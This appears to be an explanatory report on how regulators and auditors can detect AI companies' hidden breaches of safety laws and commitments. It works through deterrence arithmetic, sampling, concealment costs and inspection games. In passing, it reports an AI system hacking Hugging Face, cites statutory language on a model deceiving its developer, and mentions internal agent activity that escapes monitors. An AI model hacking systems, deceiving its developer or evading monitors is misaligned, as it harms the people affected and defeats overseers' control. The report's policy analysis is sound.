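# Monitoring AI developers for hidden breaches of their safety obligations

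## What AI developers owe, and how a breach stays hidden

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers and regulators call these companies frontier developers. Over the past few years, they have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, control how their staff use unreleased models, and report serious incidents. Governments have started to turn these promises into law. A monitoring regime is the system of reports, reviews, inspections and consequences used to check that a developer meets these obligations.

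Monitoring AI developers is hard because they hold most of the evidence. Outsiders can question a released model, but they cannot see a test result that the developer left out of its report, a model that only staff use, or a message in which an engineer warned that a safeguard had stopped working. This allows hidden non-compliance, which is a breach that the developer knows about, or could easily discover, and does not disclose.

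### The obligations and the checks behind them

Most of the duties depend on the developer's safety framework, its published rules for testing its models and for what it will do at given levels of risk. A typical framework names a dangerous ability (such as giving expert help with a biological weapon), describes the tests that would reveal it, and commits the company to a response if a model has it, such as tighter security or a delayed release.

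Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to have one since January 2026. The statute, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), leaves most of the content to the company. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use, and the developer must then comply with what it wrote. A company that promises only to "consider appropriate testing", rather than to run a specific test before release, has therefore created almost no duty that anyone can check.

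In addition to the framework, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. Catastrophic risk means roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. It must also report "critical safety incidents", which the statute defines narrowly. As the statute is worded, if a model breaks into another company's systems and injures nobody, the incident does not count unless the damage reaches catastrophic scale or the model deceived its own developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

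*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. The verification part is less developed. The statute requires no audit and creates no inspectorate, though the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and the law protects certain safety staff who report violations. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties.

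New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) attributes the rewrite to Hochul's objection that the original law's broad duties were not specific enough. The amendments bring it close to California's law. The main new feature is an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules, so it may be able to tighten what developers must report without a new statute. It shares enforcement with the Attorney General, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Large developers must also send it confidential quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments, according to PolicyRisk's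 bill summary, *New York S 8828*. Hochul negotiated much lower fines before signing the original bill, and the New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest".

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, copies much of the California text and adds an annual audit by an independent third party. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California's nor New York's law requires such an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them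 on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and sends the same redacted copy to the state.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Companies that sign it commit to keeping a safety framework and sending a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Articles 91 and 92 of the Act let the Commission demand documents and, if those do not settle whether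 a provider complies, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Under the Act as adopted, these powers and the power to fine providers apply from 2 August 2026. The powers to demand documents and evaluate models are meant for investigating questions as they arise rather than for routine inspection.

AI developers have also made promises that no law backs. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to run internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended), have an internal team check that the controls work, have an independent external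 auditor check them too, and have an independent board committee read the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The findings go to the board, and none of the four layers provides for reporting them to a regulator or the public.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, who added that the companies were already doing, or had already promised to do, some of what it calls for. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. After a later meeting, on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies only "will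 aim" to have the board committee meet by that January date, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Regime | Start | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Review by outsiders | Maximum penalty | Source |
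|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No audit duty | $1 million per violation | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No audit duty | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | PolicyRisk; New York Law Journal |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Illinois General Assembly |
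| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Text of the Act |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | None | External auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 | None | Stan |

A million dollars is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the three state laws count as large.

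### Five kinds of hidden breach

The simplest kind of hidden breach is a false statement. For example, a developer might report that outside testers spent three weeks on its new model when they had two days with an early copy. California and Illinois both forbid materially false or misleading statements of this sort. Catching one requires a second record to compare with the claim, such as the access logs or the testers' own account.

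An omission is harder to catch because every sentence in the report can be true. Suppose a developer ran six tests but left out the one in which the model crossed a danger threshold. Nothing in the report would show that a test was missing. Redactions are easier to notice. The state laws let developers redact what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or security, but developers must generally describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

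A developer can also fail to mention a whole model or training run. Something close to this happened in late 2022, although no statute was involved. Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The two companies had a joint safety board to review such deployments, but the board had not reviewed this one and could not ask about a test it didn't know about. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied his account, then confirmed it after looking again.

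A breach can also stay hidden when the version of a model that passed a safety test is not the version in use. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high score for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned the score, and the public got a different one. This was not a breach of a safety duty, since Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version and LMArena measures popularity rather than safety, but it shows how easily one name can cover two models. Developers keep adjusting models after testing them, so a safety result for last month's version may be weak evidence about today's. The California and Illinois laws require a new report when a model is "substantially modified", but each developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

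Finally, a developer can quietly rewrite a commitment that it is about to break. Suppose its framework requires certain tests before any internal use of a new model, and a week before staff start using one, the developer changes the requirement to "before public release". It now complies with its framework, but it may have breached its duty, in both California and Illinois, to publish any material change with a justification. The law allows 30 days for that, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change is material. Outsiders can catch a silent edit if somebody kept the old version and compares it with the new one.

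### Concealed breaches and unnoticed ones

Some breaches go undisclosed because the developer has not noticed them. A safeguard can fail without anyone at the company realising, or a team can skip a required test because nobody told it the framework had changed. Outsiders see the same clean public record whether a breach is unnoticed or concealed, but the two call for different remedies. A developer that has not noticed a fault will usually help a competent reviewer find it, while one that is hiding a fault will choose which files the reviewer sees and prepare the staff the reviewer meets. The threat of a penalty can discourage concealment, but it does little about a fault nobody knew of, and it can backfire if a company concludes that it is safer not to look.

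It can be hard to say whether a large company knew about a breach, because people in one office may know things that people in another do not. Duball relays a New York Times report that staff at OpenAI had raised concerns about security, and that the company had ignored them, months before one of its AI systems hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some employees evidently knew of the weakness, but if an executive had then signed a reassuring statement, they might have believed it. The definition of hidden non-compliance includes breaches that a developer could easily have discovered, because otherwise the ignorance of senior staff would excuse almost any breach.

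California and Illinois law treat a developer's ignorance of its own breach differently from one provision to the next. Both states ban false statements but exempt those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone is not enough. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and on a literal reading the deadline never starts for a company that never investigates. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer learns facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company gains less by leaving a suspicious log unread. Both states also penalize a developer for failing to follow its own framework, whether or not anyone noticed the failure, at least on the face of the text.

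### Correct declarations and complete ones

A developer's activity is declared if the developer tells a reviewer about it, and undeclared otherwise. A reviewer can ask whether each declaration is correct and, separately, whether the declarations together are complete.

Suppose a developer lists ten training runs. An auditor picks four, compares them with the company's records and finds every detail accurate. This is good evidence that the listed entries are accurate, but not evidence about whether the developer left out an eleventh run. Checking more of the ten would not help. To check for omissions, the auditor has to start from something other than the list, such as the company's total computing time, and see whether the ten runs account for it. Financial auditors routinely work in both directions. They trace ledger entries back to receipts to see whether the entries are real, and they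 trace receipts forward to the ledger to see whether anything is missing.

Until 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked the nuclear material that states had declared, and Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside the facilities that the agency was inspecting. Since that failure, the agency has treated checking whether states have declared everything as a separate task.

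A developer's disclosures can be incorrect, because they contain false statements, or incomplete, because they omit facts or whole models. The American state laws do less to ensure completeness. California requires a report on each model when the developer deploys it, which the statute defines as making it available to third parties, so a model that only staff use never requires one. The periodic summary to the state covers "any assessment" of internal risk, so a developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarise. From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement with their business names, offices, owners and contacts, but they will not have to list their models in it. The Illinois audit could in principle reveal an undeclared model, since the framework has to cover internal use and the auditor can request the materials needed to check it. But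 the audit does not cover incident reporting, which is in a separate section of the Act, so an auditor could find that a developer substantially complied in a year when it did not disclose a serious incident.

The European Act comes closer to requiring an inventory. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, which gives the AI Office at least a partial list. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of who and what it covers, and must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify those definitions.

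### Choices in designing a monitoring regime

Designers of a monitoring regime have to decide whether to assess developers individually, as a group or against one another. An individual review, such as the Illinois audit, assesses one developer and produces findings about it. A collective evaluation assesses several developers but publishes findings only about the group. Companies may disclose more when the findings don't name them, though each also has less to fear from a bad result. A comparative evaluation ranks developers against one another, sometimes to choose whom to audit. Under any of these approaches, scrutiny can be uniform or vary with a developer's risk, size or record, which is called tiering. The state laws already tier crudely by placing heavier duties on companies above a revenue threshold.

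The choice of reviewer matters as much. The reviewer can be a team inside the company, an auditor the company hires, a government office, or a group of outsiders who work inside the developer for a time with access like an employee's (known as embedded assessment). States have begun to consider who is qualified to do this work. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures of 2026, one to develop standards for AI auditors and the other to bar unregistered auditors from practising, and a Virginia law that commissions recommendations on licensing them. Reviewers who rely on what the developer hands over will mostly test whether that information is correct. To check that nothing is missing, they need evidence the developer did not select, such as its suppliers' records or its staff's testimony.

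One measure for comparing designs is the assurance level, which is how confident a reviewer can be in a conclusion, given the access and time it had. A finding of no breach deserves more confidence after three months with an employee's login than after two days with a folder of documents. Illinois partly accounts for this by requiring each audit report to state its methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed.

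Detection probability is the chance that someone finds a given breach. It equals the chance of an inspection multiplied by the chance that an inspection reveals the breach. If a regulator inspects half of all developers each year, and an inspection exposes one hidden breach in five, the detection probability is one in ten. Auditing every large developer every year, as Illinois plans to do from 2028, makes an inspection certain for those developers but no more likely to reveal a breach. If those audits also exposed one hidden breach in five, the detection probability would be one in five.

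## How likely detection must be to deter a breach

A one-in-five chance of detection may be more than enough to deter a breach or far too little, depending on how much the developer would gain from the breach and how much it would lose if caught.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a set of tests before release, and skipping them would earn the company an extra $20 million because its model reaches customers sooner. Call this gain g. If a reviewer detects the breach, the company forfeits the gain and pays a penalty, F. With a detection probability of p, the breach earns the company, on average,

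(1 − p) × g − p × F.

Complying earns it nothing extra. A company that cares only about money will therefore comply when p is greater than

g / (g + F).

With a $1 million fine, the most that any of the three state laws allows for a first violation, p must exceed 20/21, or about 95%. With a $100 million penalty, p must exceed 20/120, or about 17%.

The formula understates the detection probability needed when a company keeps its gain after being caught. For example, a company that released its model early may keep the customers it won. The breach then earns g − p × F on average, so p must exceed g/F to deter it. In this case, a $1 million fine cannot deter a breach that gains the company $20 million, even if detection is certain.

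| Penalty | Detection needed if the company forfeits the $20 million | Detection needed if it keeps the $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 95% | No level is enough |
| $3 million | 87% | No level is enough |
| $50 million | 29% | 40% |
| $100 million | 17% | 20% |
| $300 million | 6% | 7% |

The state fines apply per violation, so the chance of detection needed to deter a breach may depend heavily on how a court counts violations. If skipping the tests counted as twenty violations, each fined $1 million, the chance needed would fall from 95% to 50%.

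### Losses other than fines

F is everything the company loses if its breach is detected, and the fine may be a small part of it. The European Union caps the fine at 3% of turnover, which is $300 million for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. Article 93 of the AI Act also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The same company takes in about $27 million a day, so four days without its main product would cost it over $100 million in revenue. It might also lose customers or a government contract, and people harmed by the model might sue.

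Most of these losses depend on publicity. Under the White House accord, the auditors' findings go to the company's own board, so customers would have nothing to react to. The losses are also hard to predict, and executives can be deterred only by the loss they expect when they decide whether to commit a breach. If they have watched rivals survive several scandals, they may not expect to lose much.

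The most a firm can lose if it is caught is its whole business. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, Lukyanov (2026) models a firm whose relationship with the regulator ends as soon as an audit detects a violation, which could represent losing a licence or a contract. Such a firm may comply even when a single breach looks profitable, because if caught it would also lose its future earnings.

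The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a regulator could, in theory, set enormous penalties and hardly inspect at all. As *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* summarises his argument, if offenders care only about average outcomes, the regulator can raise the fine, cut inspections and get the same compliance for less money. Staněk (2019), in *Tax and Regulatory Compliance*, lists some practical obstacles: the law may cap the penalty, people may think a rare and severe penalty unfair, and the offender may not have enough money to pay.

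False accusations are another problem. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies organisations that check applicants' claims, such as lenders verifying income. Applicants respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by what they stand to lose, so an organisation can get the same honesty from many checks with mild penalties or from few checks with severe ones. An organisation that does not bear the harm of wrongly accusing honest people prefers few checks and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers many checks and mild penalties.

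### What a sample of checks can find

Whether an audit can reach a 17% chance of detection, let alone 95%, depends on how much the auditor examines and how often it recognises a fault. Suppose an auditor inspects 8 of a developer's 20 safety controls, chosen at random, and recognises a fault 80% of the time. If one control is faulty, the auditor has a 40% chance of inspecting it, and so a 32% chance (0.4 × 0.8) of catching the fault. Over three such audits, the chance of catching it at least once is about 69% (1 − 0.68³).

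Under the deterrence condition, a 32% chance of detection and a $1 million fine deter only breaches worth less than about $470,000. With the same chance of detection, a $100 million fine deters breaches worth up to about $47 million.

The 69% figure assumes that the auditor draws a fresh random sample each time and that a fault missed once is no harder to find the next time. If the auditor checked the same eight controls every year, faults in the other twelve would never be caught, and the chance of catching a given fault in three audits would fall to about 40%. If the auditor drew fresh samples but its method could never recognise a fifth of faults, perhaps because the developer had disguised them well, three audits would catch a given fault about 63% of the time, and no number of audits could raise that above 80%.

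Nuclear inspectors start from the detection probability they want and work out how many items to check. If a site declares N items, D of them are faulty, and the inspectors will accept a probability β (beta) of missing every faulty one, the number to check is approximately

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)).

An inspector who checks n of N items misses any particular faulty one with probability 1 − n/N, and misses all D faulty items with probability roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

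Suppose a developer declares 200 AI systems and the reviewer wants a 90% chance of finding a problem (β = 0.1). If four systems are faulty, the reviewer must check about 88. If only one is faulty, the reviewer must check 180. A single hidden breach therefore takes many more checks to find than a widespread one. This is a problem for AI oversight because one dangerous model may matter more than dozens of sloppy records. Nuclear inspectors can often rule out the single-fault case. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount that matters for a bomb, so if each item holds 2 kilograms, a state would have to divert four items to get that much.

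The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every faulty item it checks. If the inspector recognises only 80% of faults, checking 88 systems gives about an 82% chance of finding at least one of four, and getting back to 90% takes about 110 checks. If just one system is faulty, even checking all 200 gives only an 80% chance of finding it.

The reviewer cannot sample systems that the developer never declared. If the reviewer has a 90% chance of finding a breach that involves a declared system, but half of all breaches involve undeclared ones, its overall chance of finding a breach is 45%. A developer that plans a breach will presumably prefer to use an undeclared system.

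### Paying to hide a breach

A developer can spend money to make detection less likely, so the reviewer does not fully control the detection probability used in the arithmetic so far. The developer could discuss a failed test only by phone, or prepare a tidy set of files for the auditor. Heyes (1994) cites extensive anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere have made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine.

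A company that intends to breach gains from spending another dollar on concealment if that dollar reduces its expected loss from detection, p × (g + F), by more than a dollar. A larger penalty makes any given cut in the probability of detection worth more, so the company will spend more on hiding the breach.

Suppose the company in the $20 million example, which faces a 32% chance of detection, can spend $5 million on concealment to lower that chance to 10%. With a $1 million fine, concealment isn't worth the money, so the company breaches openly and a reviewer catches it 32% of the time. If the penalty is $100 million, an open breach would lose the company $18.4 million on average, but a concealed one earns it 0.9 × $20 million − 0.1 × $100 million − $5 million, or $3 million. The company still breaches, and the reviewer now catches it only 10% of the time. With these numbers, the penalty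 has to exceed $130 million before the company complies, compared with $42.5 million if it couldn't conceal the breach.

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one when offenders can pay to avoid detection. Money spent on hiding a breach is a waste for society even when the breach would have happened anyway.

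In a model of price-fixing cartels, Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) found that higher fines lead the cartel to invest more in avoiding detection. Because detection is then less likely, the cartel may overcharge its customers by more. In their model, this happens only where a leniency programme is in force.

Laboratory experiments support the basic mechanism. In a 2009 experiment by Bayer and Sutter, which Staněk describes, participants could evade a tax and pay to hide the evasion. Higher penalties led them to spend more on hiding, as the theory predicted. In Staněk's own experiment, more frequent audits raised both compliance and spending on concealment. This is better than a rise in concealment alone, but part of the extra auditing is wasted.

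A regulator can also make concealment more expensive. In the example above, the $100 million penalty would deter the breach if the same concealment cost more than $8 million instead of $5 million. A duty to keep tamper-proof logs or a separate penalty for destroying evidence might raise the cost of concealment. But a developer can also conceal a problem at almost no cost by not running the test that might reveal it. Better logs do not prevent this, so the rules have to require the test.

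### When the inspector chooses too

An inspector with limited staff has to decide which developers to visit, and visiting one that is probably complying looks like a waste. Game theorists call the contest between inspector and developer an inspection game.

Suppose the breach is still worth $20 million to the developer and the penalty is $100 million. An inspection costs the inspector $1 million and has a 50% chance of revealing a breach if there is one. Catching a breach is worth $10 million to the inspector, counting the harm prevented and the credit earned. If the developer breaches with probability a, an inspection is worth an average of 0.5 × a × $10 million, which exceeds its cost only if a is above 20%. Because an inspection has only a 50% chance of revealing a breach, the detection probability reaches the 17% threshold when the chance of an inspection reaches one in three.

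Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the developer always complied, the inspector would stop inspecting, and the developer would start to breach. If the developer always breached, the inspector would always inspect, and the developer would go back to complying. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the developer breaches at random 20% of the time and the inspector inspects at random a third of the time.

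Now raise the penalty to $180 million. The developer's threshold falls, so an inspection rate of one in five is enough to make it indifferent between breaching and complying. The inspector's calculation does not involve the penalty at all, so the breach rate that makes an inspection worthwhile is still 20%. The higher penalty has cut inspections from 33% to 20% and left breaches where they were. In general, if an inspection costs c and reveals a breach with probability d, and a catch is worth B to the inspector,

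inspection rate = g / (d × (g + F)), and breach rate = c / (d × B).

Tsebelis (1990) argued that this result, sometimes called the paradox of penalties, holds under many conditions. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, describes how each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. On this logic, a regulator would reduce breaches by changing the inspector's incentives. In the example, halving the cost of an inspection would cut the breach rate from 20% to 10%. Raising the chance that an inspection reveals a breach from 50% to 80% would instead cut the rate to 12.5%.

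Agarwal, Lin and colleagues found the same structure in AI training in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026). One model writes answers and a second decides whether to audit them. In equilibrium, punishing bad answers more harshly reduces auditing rather than bad answers. To address this, they used a controller that keeps adjusting both models' rewards during training. On programming tasks, it reduced hallucinations (confident wrong answers) by up to 52%.

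The paradox applies only when the inspector has enough staff to reach the equilibrium inspection rate. Suppose the inspector can visit a developer at most a quarter of the time. With a $100 million penalty, deterrence requires a rate of one in three, which is beyond the inspector's capacity, so the developer breaches every time. With a $180 million penalty, the required rate is one in five, which the inspector can manage, and the breach rate falls from 100% to 20%. With a $1 million fine, the required rate would be 190%, which is impossible. For breaches of this size, state fines are so far below the range where the paradox applies that raising them could only help, ignoring any effect on concealment.

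The result also assumes that the size of the penalty does not affect how much the inspecting agency gains from catching a breach. If the agency kept the fines it collected, or if larger fines improved its reputation, a higher penalty would give it more reason to inspect, and breaches would fall. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, a 2016 CESifo working paper, argues on related grounds that the paradox is misleading for tax evasion, because the taxpayer's and the tax authority's payoffs are not independent.

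People also may not reason as the theory requires. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) ran two laboratory experiments and concluded that punishment does deter. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations in which limited numbers of inspectors and citizens imitate one another instead of calculating an equilibrium. These results are only partly reassuring, because a large AI company with a legal department may behave more like the calculating player in the theory than a student in a laboratory does.

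### Fixing the inspection rate in advance

An inspector can avoid the paradox by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in *Inspection games*. In the example with the $100 million penalty, committing to inspect slightly more than a third of the time makes any breach unprofitable on average, so the developer always complies. The inspector visits about as often as before, but the breach rate drops from 20% to zero. A higher penalty now becomes useful too. At $180 million, inspecting just over a fifth of the time achieves full compliance at a lower cost.

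The promise is hard to keep. Once the developer complies, the inspections find nothing, and after several years of clean reports a finance ministry may well ask why it is paying for them. If the developer expects the inspector to give in, the two are back in the original game. Writing the rate into law, as Illinois does with its annual audit, makes it harder to abandon. But the law can fix only how often audits happen, so an auditor can keep to the schedule and still lower the probability of detection by doing shallower work each year.

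The inspector should announce the inspection rate but keep the dates and the sample secret. Von Stengel (2014) studied an inspector who must spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer period. If the developer can see that the year's only inspection is over, it can breach freely until the next one. This is less of a problem when the audit examines reliable records for the whole year than when the inspector can see only what is happening that day.

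Commitment also has a drawback, since an inspector bound to a schedule is less free to respond to what it sees. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, compare an enforcer that commits first with one that waits and matches its effort to the actual level of non-compliance. They find that the value of committing depends on the circumstances. Waiting makes sense only if the enforcer can observe the breach and still repair the harm, and it can't observe a hidden breach. A regulator could combine the two approaches by guaranteeing a minimum rate of inspection and keeping some staff in reserve for tips, incidents and developers with a poor record.

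### What developers learn from missed audits

Developers may not believe the announced rate. In Lukyanov's model, a firm doesn't know whether its inspector is functioning or constrained. A functioning inspector chooses between low and high effort, and with high effort it audits often. A constrained inspector lacks the staff or access to audit more than occasionally. Both the firm and the inspector can see whether an audit took place. Each time an expected audit doesn't happen, the firm grows more confident that the inspector is constrained.

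One of Lukyanov's numerical examples shows how quickly this can happen. The firm initially thinks the inspector is equally likely to be constrained, auditing 2% of the time, or functioning, auditing 80% of the time at full effort, so the expected audit rate is 41%. In this example, a single breach is profitable when the expected rate is below about 22%. After one missed audit, the firm uses Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) to raise its estimate of the chance that the inspector is constrained from 50% to 83%, and the expected rate falls to 15%. If an audit had taken place and found nothing, the expected rate would have risen to about 78%.

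Lukyanov calls the result a capacity trap. After enough missed audits, firms stop believing in their inspector's ability, and every firm that is willing to breach does so. This happens even if the inspector is functioning, working as hard as it can, and as able as before.

How soon this would happen in practice is unclear. A firm that cares about its future may hold back even when a single breach looks profitable. Lukyanov proves that a firm will breach after enough missed audits in a row. For a firm that values next period's income at 90% of this period's, the proof guarantees this only after 575 missed audits, and for a more patient firm, at 99%, only after 9,892. Firms might breach much sooner.

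Under the model, a new AI regulator does better by completing a few audits early and making sure every developer knows about them. Announcing an ambitious programme and completing only half of it would be worse than promising less. Lukyanov also compares inspectorates with the same average audit rate and finds that deterrence lasts longer through a silence when the worst-case rate is higher, even if the best-case rate is lower. The benefit may be small. In the worked example, raising the worst-case rate reduced total losses over two periods by less than 0.2%.

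### Evidence from taxpayers and workplaces

Most of the evidence on whether people respond to detection probability comes from studies of tax compliance. In a typical laboratory experiment, participants receive some money, report how much they received, pay tax on what they report, and face a known chance of an audit. In one experiment that Staněk reviews, participants reported 23% of their income when the audit probability was 2%, 29% when it was 10%, and 73% when it was 50%.

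Fines had weaker and less consistent effects. In one experiment, raising the fine made no difference when the audit probability was 5% but increased compliance when it was 30% or 60%. In another, a higher fine had almost no effect at 10% but increased compliance at 30%. The deterrence condition partly explains this pattern, since even a larger fine is a small expected loss when multiplied by a very small probability. Participants may also ignore a risk that seems remote. For AI developers, these results suggest that higher fines will achieve little until the chance of detection is substantial.

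Field experiments found similar but smaller effects. Danish taxpayers were 2 percentage points more likely to increase their reported income if a letter told them they would certainly be audited than if they received no letter, and 1.1 points more likely if the letter gave a 50% chance. In Uruguay, researchers sent letters to over 20,000 firms, some of which quoted audit probabilities and fines. Those letters raised tax payments, but the size of the quoted numbers made no difference. The firms apparently responded to being reminded of audits rather than to the specific probabilities and fines.

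Many people comply even when, by the formula, they would gain from a breach. Staněk notes that audit rates and penalties are usually so low that most purely self-interested taxpayers would evade, yet most people pay. Conscience, social pressure and overestimates of the chance of an audit may explain some of this. Some AI developers will likewise keep their promises at detection probabilities well below the threshold, but the threshold still matters for those that would not.

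The best evidence that inspections change what companies do, and not only what they report, comes from workplace safety. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or made companies more likely to close.

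Because the workplaces were selected at random, the difference is unlikely to come from inspectors choosing those that were about to improve anyway. But the study cannot separate deterrence from help. Some employers probably fixed hazards because they feared a penalty, and others because an inspector pointed out a danger they had not noticed. Inspections of AI developers could also work in both ways, but inspectors can help only with the faults they can see. The improvement in workplaces was measurable because injuries lead to medical records and compensation claims, whereas a safety test that a developer quietly skipped may leave no record.

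## Reviewing one developer at a time

The annual audit in Illinois is a compliance review, which checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such reviews could work. A developer could pass one and still take serious risks if its framework requires little. Other reviews check whether a developer's claims about risk are justified.

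Much of the published evidence on reviews of individual developers comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models and has worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

### From scope to follow-up

Suppose an outside team wants to know whether a developer properly monitors the AI agents that its own staff use. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code.) The team and the developer first agree on a scope, meaning the systems, period and claims that the review will cover. The result can depend on this scope. If it includes only the agents that engineers use for coding, the team may correctly report good monitoring without looking at the agents that run experiments overnight. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that auditors be free to adjust the scope as they learn more,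 and that their report list and explain every exclusion.

The developer then gives the team access, which might mean a folder of documents, interviews with staff or a login to the monitoring system. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the developer grant requests for information by default and explain any refusal. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor count a refusal against the company if it has no good reason, as auditing standards in finance allow. A developer with something to hide would then gain less by refusing.

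The team next gathers evidence from several sources and compares them. The developer might state in its documents that monitoring covers 99% of agent activity. An engineer may know about activity that never reaches the monitors. The team can also run a test agent through the live system to see whether anything flags it. Charnock and colleagues, citing Homewood's work, note that employees may tell reviewers in casual conversation about worries they have not raised with management. Employees may also hold back, out of legal caution or because of pressure inside the organisation.

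The developer reads the team's draft findings. This is useful because outsiders can easily misunderstand an unfamiliar system, but it also lets the company press for softer wording. Brundage and colleagues suggest documenting the company's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final record, so that readers can see what it disputed and how the auditors responded.

The developer usually also has a right to redact the report before publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed limiting that right to material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. A developer could not then remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues would also have the reviewers keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

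The board and senior executives might receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted copy. Some agreements could include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings altogether. If the developer used it, the public would learn only that a review took place, and might wrongly take that as a good sign.

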